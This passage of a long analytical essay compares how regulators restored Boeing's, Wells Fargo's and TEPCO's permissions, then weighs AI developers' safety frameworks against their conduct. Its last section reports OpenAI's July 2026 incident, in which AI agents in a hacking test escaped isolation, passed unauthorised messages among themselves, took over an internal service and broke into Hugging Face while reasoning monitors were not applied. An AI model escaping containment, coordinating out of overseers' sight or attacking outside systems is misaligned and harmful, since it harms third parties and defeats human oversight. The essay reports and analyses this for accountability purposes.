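| 9 February | TEPCO starts the reactor again |
| 12 March | An alarm indicates a possible electrical leak, which turns out to be a damaged part |
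| 22 March | Power generation resumes |
| 16 April | Commercial operation begins, about 50 days late |

The dates come from *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (The Japan News, 2026), *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan* (Kyodo News) and *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs* (Jiji Press). TEPCO plans to run the reactor until its next regular inspection in April 2027.

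The stops were expensive. *Nhật Bản*, on the Vietnamese news site Soha, cites Nikkei for TEPCO's estimate that one reactor could add about 100 billion yen to its profit. If that is an annual figure, a 50-day delay cost roughly 14 billion yen. TEPCO's willingness to stop therefore counts somewhat in its favour. But a careless operator would probably have stopped too, because the NRA and most of Japan's press were watching. How TEPCO handles an ambiguous alarm in its third or fourth year of routine operation will be better evidence.

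### Where the methods differ

| | Boeing | Wells Fargo | TEPCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator held back | Building more than 38 of the 737 MAX a month | Growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 | Moving fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and so restarting it |
| Main condition | The FAA is satisfied with quality control | The bank carries out approved plans and passes an outside review | The plant qualifies again for normal inspection |
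| Who checked | FAA inspectors, partly using Boeing's figures | Outside experts, then the Federal Reserve | NRA inspectors |
| Time until the regulator relaxed or lifted the restriction | 21 months | 7 years and 4 months | 2 years and 8 months |
| How the permission returned | 42 a month, then 47 | All at once, with other requirements in force for nine more months | All at once, followed by a restart in stages |

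All three regulators set conditions they could check at least partly by counting or inspecting something, and observed the company for a long time. Each also had someone outside the company verify the results. They tied the end of each restriction to evidence rather than a fixed date, so the company could not just wait for it to expire.

The regulators could also take permissions away. The NRA did so in 2021, little more than three years after it had judged TEPCO fit. The Federal Reserve's order allowed it to add limits if Wells Fargo made too little progress, but that order ended in March 2026, so the Fed would presumably have to begin a new enforcement action. The FAA still has inspectors in Boeing's factories and has twice withdrawn the right to issue certificates, so a threat to do so again is believable. Withdrawing a permission becomes harder, however, once airlines, customers or a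 power grid depend on it.

Boeing's recovery is the closest to graded restoration, since the FAA could see how its factories coped with 42 aircraft a month before it allowed 47. Suppose a careful manufacturer has a 95% chance of keeping its quality steady through an increase, and a careless one has a 70% chance. If an observer initially considers the two equally likely, one successful increase raises the probability that the company is careful to 58%, and three raise it to 71%. This assumes that each increase is an independent test. If Boeing had ample staff and time for every increase, three successes would reveal little more than one.

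The Federal Reserve gave Wells Fargo its whole permission back at once, so it could not observe the bank at, say, 5% above the old limit before deciding whether to allow more. Keeping the rest of the order in force for nine months only partly made up for this. TEPCO's gradual restart mainly tested equipment that had been idle since 2012. It also showed how the crews reacted to alarms, but security problems had led to the ban, and raising a reactor's power does not test security.

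### Completed tasks and changed habits

It is easier for a regulator to check that a company has written a procedure than to check that staff follow it when they are busy. Conditions for restoring a permission therefore tend to emphasise tasks, such as writing procedures, and a company can concentrate on completing them. Wells Fargo's internal papers show that the bank did this.

*The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, draws on emails and regulators' notes of meetings. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank itself had asked for the September 2018 deadline. Its board then wanted the reforms in place by the end of July. A representative of the bank's internal audit department said this would leave too little time to find out whether the reforms worked. A senior executive wished for more time, but the board was pressing to meet the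 date.

The Federal Reserve found the first plans, from April 2018, too incomplete to evaluate. A director wondered afterwards whether the bank had "rushed the job in our zeal to clear this hurdle quickly". In June the chief executive, Tim Sloan, formally asked for more time to develop "a robust response". Two days earlier he had told fellow directors that his team was confident of resubmitting on time, but he asked anyway, partly to reinforce to the Federal Reserve that the bank cared most about getting the work right. The Federal Reserve rejected the revised plans too, in March 2019, and pointed out errors such as "illogical timeframes".

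Its staff had noted in January that the bank's leaders were still shaping the reforms around getting the cap lifted by the end of the year. The order required the bank to map its business processes, and in April the chief risk officer, Amanda Norton, passed on a warning that "corners are being cut" in that work. She insisted that shortcuts were unacceptable for something so basic. Her email counts in the bank's favour because it shows that a senior person objected and put the problem on the agenda for a meeting that week.

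The House Financial Services Committee staff were arguing a case and chose which emails to quote, and the full committee never adopted their report. The events are poor evidence about the bank in 2025, because they took place at least six years before the cap ended and Sloan left in 2019. But they do show that a company can treat restoration as a project to finish, and that a regulator can notice this and refuse to go along with it.

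The FAA and Boeing face a similar difficulty. Fewer hours of rework may mean that mechanics are making fewer mistakes, or that they are reporting fewer of them. Because Whitaker named no target, Boeing could not aim for a number, but outsiders also could not check whether it had met the standard. A regulator could help outsiders judge progress and still make the standard harder to game by publishing the measures and results but not announcing some of its checks in advance. At Wells Fargo, for example, it might ask randomly chosen branch staff what happened the last time they missed a sales target.

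### Pressure to restore output

Regulators are under pressure too. The Spokesman-Review reports that faster production is crucial for Boeing to pay down its debts, and that orders for its aircraft feature prominently in US trade agreements. The US government therefore gains from higher output while one of its agencies decides whether to allow it. In Japan, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi is pushing for more reactors to restart, and that the country needs electricity during a global oil crisis. TEPCO also needs money to clean up Fukushima and compensate victims, which is harder to raise if the regulator keeps its reactors shut.

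A useful test is whether a regulator ever said no while under such pressure. The NRA did in May 2023, when TEPCO had satisfied it on most items but not all. The Federal Reserve rejected two sets of plans from one of the largest banks in the United States. The FAA is harder to judge this way because, when Whitaker said in May 2024 that the cap would stay, Boeing had already slowed its production lines and had not asked for an increase.

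Critics think the Federal Reserve gave in eventually. The day after the cap ended, Senator Warren and Representative Maxine Waters asked it to reverse the decision, in a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025). They listed three recent actions against Wells Fargo:

- In September 2024 another banking regulator required it to correct weaknesses in its controls against money laundering.
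- In December the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued it and two other banks over fraud on the payment network Zelle.
- In January 2025 its investment advisers agreed to pay $35 million over how they handled clients' cash.

The letter also cited a survey by the Committee for Better Banks, a group set up by a trade union, in which 84% of branch workers were worried about pressure from sales goals.

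The lawsuit was only an accusation. The other two cases are evidence of weak controls, though some of the conduct may have been years old, and most very large banks get into trouble with some regulator. The survey came from a group campaigning against the bank's management, and the workers who answered may have been unusually unhappy. Its findings are still worrying, because sales pressure was at the centre of the original scandal and workers would be the first to feel it.

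The critics' strongest argument is about openness. They complained that the Federal Reserve had justified its decision with a vague two-page order, and asked for five years of examination reports. *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal* (Schroeder and Anand, 2025) reports the official explanation that the bank had made "substantial progress" and had met the conditions. The Federal Reserve may well have had good evidence for this, and Barr, who had led its bank supervision until earlier that year, also supported the decision. But outsiders could not see the evidence, whereas the NRC published much of its reasoning about Davis-Besse.

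### Reviewers whom the company pays

The Federal Reserve's order required Wells Fargo to arrange its own outside reviews. To protect the reviewers' independence, the Federal Reserve could veto the choice of experts and the scope of their work. It could also demand extra reviews if the results did not convince it. But Wells Fargo still hired the reviewers, which gave them the same reason to be lenient as consultants hired by nuclear operators. The FAA and the NRA avoided this problem by using their own inspectors, though the NRA needed thousands of hours to examine security at a single plant.

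The US Justice Department's corporate monitors are also paid by the companies they oversee. When prosecutors suspect that a company has broken the law, they sometimes agree not to prosecute if it pays a penalty and reforms. They may also require it to accept a monitor, who typically checks for a few years whether the reforms are working. In one such agreement, with the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb in 2005, the monitor reported every quarter to the Justice Department, and senior managers could read a report only after the department had reviewed it, which made it harder for them to get it softened. But monitors' reports rarely become public, so outsiders usually can't tell how strict a monitor was.

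### What happened after corporate monitors left

The best systematic evidence on whether improvements outlast supervision comes from these monitorships. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) examines 193 agreements between the Justice Department and US-listed companies from 2001 to 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. It compares how the number of later violations of all kinds, from bribery to pollution, changed at companies with and without a monitor.

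While a monitor was on site, companies committed 18–25% fewer violations than those without one. The average company in the study had 46 violations over the whole period, so this is roughly 8 to 12 fewer. After the monitor left, violations rose to their earlier level.

Gallo and colleagues also used software to analyse how executives answered investors' questions on calls, looking for signs of the company's norms on ethics and compliance. These norms improved during the monitorship and then slipped back as well. The improvement lasted longer where the monitor had done similar work before or had stayed longer. Answers to investors are an indirect measure of how a company works, and weaker evidence than the count of violations, because executives can talk about compliance without practising it.

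Prosecutors require monitors more often after severe offences and less often when a company reported its own wrongdoing, so companies with monitors may differ from those without. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared similar companies, including ones whose agreements had similar wording, and the result held. Changes in government policy also affected which companies got a monitor, for reasons that had little to do with the companies themselves. Another possible explanation is that other regulators relax while a monitor is present and so find fewer violations. The researchers found no sign of this in environmental inspections, though they could still have missed violations that nobody discovered.

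Other research on the agreements themselves, with or without a monitor, is mixed. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) counted 38 companies that faced another federal criminal case after such an agreement. The count proves that reform often fails, but not that a conviction would have worked better. *Crime and Punishment* links the agreements to less later crime than guilty pleas, but more violations of regulations. Boeing had already had a monitor by 2009, 15 years before the door panel blew out (Ford and Hess, 2009). This one case proves little, especially if the earlier monitor was dealing with a different kind of misconduct.

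Good conduct under close supervision is weak evidence of real change, and this is the main lesson from the monitors for judging a recovery. Suppose two companies each had ten violations a year before a monitor arrived and eight while the monitor was there. If one stays at eight after the monitor leaves and the other returns to ten, nobody could have told them apart during the monitorship. BP's case is a similar reason for caution, because OSHA said the company had left hazards at Texas City uncorrected four years after the explosion.

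Regulators could therefore reduce supervision in steps too, and check after each one whether performance holds. For example, the FAA could go back to issuing Boeing's certificates itself for a few weeks a year, chosen at random and without notice, and compare its findings with those from Boeing's own weeks. If Boeing's staff had become more lenient since July 2026, the two sets of findings would eventually differ. Wells Fargo's regulators could repeat part of the last outside review two years after the order ended, when the people who prepared for it have moved to other jobs.

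## AI developers' published commitments compared with their conduct

Regulators of aircraft, banks and reactors can withhold something valuable until a company produces evidence. AI developers seldom face such a requirement. Each of the leading American developers publishes a safety framework, which sets out the risks it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. The developers largely judge for themselves whether they have followed their frameworks. Outsiders can score the frameworks and examine what a company did when a commitment became inconvenient.

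### What three scoring studies found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. The March 2026 version of the study uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it leaves the subject out and 100% if its treatment is exemplary, and firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may".

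The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors, since a company that took the best passage on each criterion would score 54%.

Three of the criteria concern culture:

| Criterion | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon 50% | Meta and Google DeepMind 10% |
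| Risk culture | NVIDIA 75%, Anthropic and xAI 50% | Eight of the twelve at 10% or below |
| Speaking up | Anthropic and G42 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75% | OpenAI 25%, most others 10% or below |

Some of these points were easy to earn. xAI got half marks for leadership commitment partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", and half marks for risk culture by saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. NVIDIA's 75% was based on more substantial plans, including regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches and protection from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, in a way that could stop them raising safety concerns publicly. That promise is worth more than a general statement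 about safety, because the company gives up a legal means of suppressing such concerns and any former employee can say whether it kept its word.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that 16 companies acted on eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and can be copied by a thief. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

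A zero meant only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. A company with excellent security might well prefer not to describe it. A large technology company could easily score on other questions, such as whether it supported initiatives to educate students and workers about AI. Wang and colleagues also point out that public information does not show whether the commitments changed what the companies did.

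The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered company documents, news reports and test results on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in six areas. The experts chose their own weights within each area, and not every expert graded every area. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

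The index concludes that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match how the companies behave. Much of the evidence is about lobbying. Reviewers contrasted the public statements of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's record on policy, which one reviewer called "largely uncooperative". They also criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and for backtracking on an Illinois bill within a month. Lobbying is useful evidence because it shows what a company wants from rules that would bind it. But a company can care about safety and still think a particular bill is badly written, so opposition to one bill is weak evidence of a poor safety culture.

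One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. This indicator measures agreement with a policy position, which a developer could reject and still be careful.

### What document scores leave out

xAI did fairly well on Stelling and colleagues' culture criteria, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Both results can be correct, since one describes what xAI wrote and the other what outsiders could find behind it. Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report of test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

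A score can also understate a company's safety practices. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils that oversaw safety decisions. A later version mentions only an "appropriate governance function", which lowered its score, although the councils may still meet. This sensitivity to wording is one reason Meta finished slightly above Google DeepMind in this study and well below it in the Future of Life Institute's index.

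Even a commitment that a company keeps may be a bad one. Stelling and colleagues, for example, checked whether a framework set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but not whether those thresholds were low enough to catch a dangerous model before release. They acknowledge that public scoring may encourage companies to write strong commitments for the sake of reputation. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third, but they disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score.

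US prosecutors ask several questions about a compliance programme, and reading a company's framework mostly helps with only the first, whether the programme is well designed. Anthropic's 90% score for speaking up doesn't show whether any employee has used the anonymous channel, or what happened to those who did. A framework would also read the same if the people inside a company who argued that a new model had crossed a threshold tended to lose the argument or leave. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

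### Rules that gave way when a model was ready

Exact limits make it easier to catch a company breaking its own rules. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The next model she describes, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have made that model more honest, but a score so close to the limit would also be expected if the company had worked on the score until it passed.

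Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to and violations of AI companies' safety policies, and she describes two less clear cases from February 2026:

- **Google** updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and its score on a difficult reasoning test rose to 84.6%, from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said that the old evaluations still applied, then that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.
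- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Under its framework, this rating appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear.

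Each company had an explanation, and Google's case may reflect poor communication. But all three interpreted their own rules in the way that allowed a release. Watchdogs look for violations, so they will miss launches that a company quietly delayed for more tests. These cases therefore show that the rules can fail under commercial pressure, but not how often they hold.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

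Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to introduce matching safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment.

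Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. The second reason was that governments had done less than it had hoped. The third was that one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

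The company said it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. It now publishes a list of measures it plans to take whatever others do, and a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. It also sets itself non-binding public goals and reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

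Executives put more emphasis on competition. One told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reports. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's own tests less trustworthy, much as Boeing or BP might get fewer reports of faults if each report stopped production.

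### Learning or retreat

Other developers have weakened their commitments too. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions at two of them:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Updates to the safety case for a model through further testing | Updates "if deemed necessary" |
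| xAI | Outside experts test its safeguards | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| xAI | Immediate notice to law enforcement | "We may notify" law enforcement |

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider competitors' models when deciding whether the risk from its own is acceptable. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise could cease to apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model.

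There is a good case for letting companies revise such promises. Anthropic wrote its policy before its models could browse the web or run code for hours. A company that kept its thresholds after discovering that its tests did not work would be following the rules mechanically, which the panel that defined safety culture in 1991 warned against. A company that paused alone might also achieve little if less careful companies then took the lead. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone together.

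Critics answer that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Competitive pressure was also foreseeable before 2026. Gallagher cites two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Promises that depend on what competitors do also weaken each other, because when one company lowers its standard, others can use that to justify lowering theirs.

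One sign that a company has learnt rather than retreated is that it found out something new that bears on the part it changed. Anthropic's trouble with its tests meets this standard, and justifies changing how it decides that a model is dangerous. It does not by itself justify continuing when a model is dangerous and the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic justified that change by pointing to the behaviour of competitors and governments. It had hoped in 2023 that governments would be coordinating by the time its models reached the higher levels, so their inaction was new information of a kind. But this change was still a retreat, even if a sensible one, because the inaction made pausing alone a greater disadvantage for Anthropic without making the model any safer.

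It also matters when an organisation changes a commitment. NASA moved the deadline for its foam investigation until after the next flights, when the original date would have interfered with a launch. xAI's case looks similar. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, omitted the thresholds. Anthropic changed its policy before it reached the levels at which it expected the safeguards to be unachievable. This was more honest than waiting for a model to fail, but it means nobody will know whether Anthropic would have paused.

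The last test is whether the company explains changes to its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, and contrasted them with Anthropic's long public explanation. Anthropic revised its policy three more times in April and May 2026, and published a marked-up copy each time. An explanation lets outsiders check the reasoning, though a company that is weakening its commitments can also write a good one. Gallagher also points out that Anthropic had published a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with SB 53, just before the law took effect. Anthropic's more detailed commitments therefore had no legal force.

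Dropping the promise should make outsiders somewhat less confident that Anthropic is careful, but not by as much as its critics suggest. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of careful developers and 80% of indifferent ones would have dropped such a promise under this much competition. Someone who had thought Anthropic equally likely to be careful or indifferent should then lower the chance that it is careful from 50% to 43%. If Anthropic had kept the promise, that chance would have risen to 67%. The credibility of its future promises has probably suffered more, because everyone now knows that it may withdraw a commitment when circumstances change.

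### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its abandoned promise to pause.

The accusation is based on public facts, but people disagree about what they mean. Anthropic argues that a careful company has to be among the leaders to influence the others. It may be right, but a company that wanted to lead and didn't care about safety would make the same argument. Outsiders therefore can't use the argument to tell whether Anthropic is careful, and have to look at what it gives up for safety.

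### What a six-week delay cost

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced such a sacrifice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company did this to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

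If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival is three months, six weeks is half of it. The company may have lost less than that, because it could use its computers for other work in the meantime. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account, points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day.

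Tech Trenches mainly objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because they never saw the original date, they will not see the training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The article also objects that the news was old, since the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The earlier disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and the company listed the delay among the things that might hurt investors. It also means the decision came before the critical statement and was not a response to it.

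A six-week delay at one company does little to slow the industry, since its rivals can carry on. But that limited effect is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, because a delay shows a company's priorities through what the company gives up, and Anthropic's stated aim was to protect and align one model. An outsider could judge that aim by checking whether the weights are harder to steal in January than in November.

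Anthropic has taken other steps that may have involved a greater sacrifice. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's account that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and gave up much of a several-month lead. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system, so even a company that cared little about safety might have hesitated to release it. When Anthropic released a successor with safeguards in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days, according to the Future of Life Institute. The six-week delay is in one way better evidence, since no regulator seems to have been demanding it.

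Anthropic has also begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

OpenAI also paused training for a few weeks in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have announced comparable delays, although a company can postpone a model without telling anyone. Hassabis has said he would support a pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that such offers from AI companies all depend on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time.

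In February, Anthropic argued that promising to stop alone made little sense while others continued. Nine months later it stopped part of its work alone, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. Perhaps it was always willing to make such sacrifices and objected only to a rigid rule, or perhaps a six-week delay was short enough to accept. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after some earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Under the old policy, outsiders at least knew in advance when Anthropic was supposed to stop, so they could have noticed if it did not.

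## OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. Although nobody had instructed them to, the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Unlike Anthropic in November, OpenAI changed its practices after a public failure, when even a company indifferent to safety would have had to do something. Its position resembles FirstEnergy's after the corrosion at Davis-Besse, except that OpenAI largely decided for itself when to resume work.

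It helps to judge OpenAI's conduct before and after the breach separately, because a shock of this size can change an organisation's priorities. The warnings before the breach show how OpenAI weighed safety against speed in the first half of 2026. Its actions since then are better evidence of its present priorities.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The most damaging facts about the earlier period come from OpenAI. On 26 August the company published a long technical report and a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Between them they describe several occasions when staff noticed that agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, were going beyond their limits:

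| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent take part in unauthorised messaging, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn of it or did not grasp what it meant |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
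| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents were back online on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

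OpenAI says that the leaders in charge on 5 July did not understand why the messages between agents mattered. It adds that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents. This explanation is plausible for the warning in May, which the team that saw it may have considered a curiosity.

It explains what happened on 27 June less well. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders had by then worked out which test the activity came from and that the agents were using an internal service to pass messages. Staff knew the main facts and let the test continue. The Washington transit authority made a similar choice about its faulty track circuit.

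Outsiders don't know what instructions the on-call staff had, whether they asked anyone senior, or what consequences stopping the test would have had. If their instructions told them to stop a test only when customers were at risk, the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote the instructions. If they were worried about delaying a release, the decision not to stop is strong evidence that OpenAI put speed ahead of safety. In August OpenAI was still reviewing how its processes had shaped the response, which could answer these questions.

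The summary leaves out the 27 June alert, so anyone who reads only the summary would miss the most revealing decision. OpenAI also concedes slightly more in the summary, which says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says they "could have".

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The June alert was alarming even without hindsight, because responders had already connected it to the agents. OpenAI may have had another warning. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited researchers who suggest that by June OpenAI knew about the hijacking of a German website and had cut off access to it. The senator asked when OpenAI had learnt that its agents might be using outside sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this.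 If OpenAI did know in June, its leaders' failure to understand the messages in July is harder to excuse.

### Two employees' emails to executives

At the end of September, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

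Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, though it recognised "a need to move faster". He did not dispute in the quoted reply that the emails exist.

OpenAI's own findings support the employees, who seem to have warned about the same gap in monitoring that the company later identified. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company had by then used what it learnt from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this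 behaviour.

If the newspaper's account is right, the reply is direct evidence of enacted priorities, because executives had to choose between more monitoring and the schedule. The main reason for caution is that journalists are more likely to hear about warnings that executives ignored than about those they acted on. The two emails would point to mistakes if 45 of 50 employees who asked for more safeguards that spring had got them, and to policy if only five had. The emails' full text would show whether the employees meant these particular tests. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and its sources inside the company were anonymous, but its reporters had seen the messages.

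Named outsiders who reported security flaws described a similar reception. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, after the breach, a report from the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation made no progress until one of its analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. In both cases the company responded well once the right person paid attention, which suggests that the problem lay in its ordinary channels.

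Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, so the problem is partly industry-wide. The New York Times reports that OpenAI has the most known cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic, told the newspaper that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, but that other companies were not much better.

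### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked two organisations to investigate the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which does AI safety research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and arranged for them to talk to staff. The two organisations took no payment, and published a 91-page report on the same day OpenAI published its own.

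The agreement covered only what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for improvement (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as the incident. That period did not include the warnings of May and June or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

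METR and Redwood's work is therefore good evidence about the models but almost none about the company's priorities. At Davis-Besse, the NRC could test a company's account by interviewing its own random sample of workers. METR and Redwood had no power to do that at OpenAI.

The arrangement is hard to interpret. A company with a lot to hide would have been reluctant to hand over unedited reasoning, and a narrow question let the investigators report within weeks. But the limits also kept them away from the decisions that would embarrass managers. It would help to know whether the investigators asked for a wider scope and how OpenAI responded.

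### The dismissal of three safety researchers

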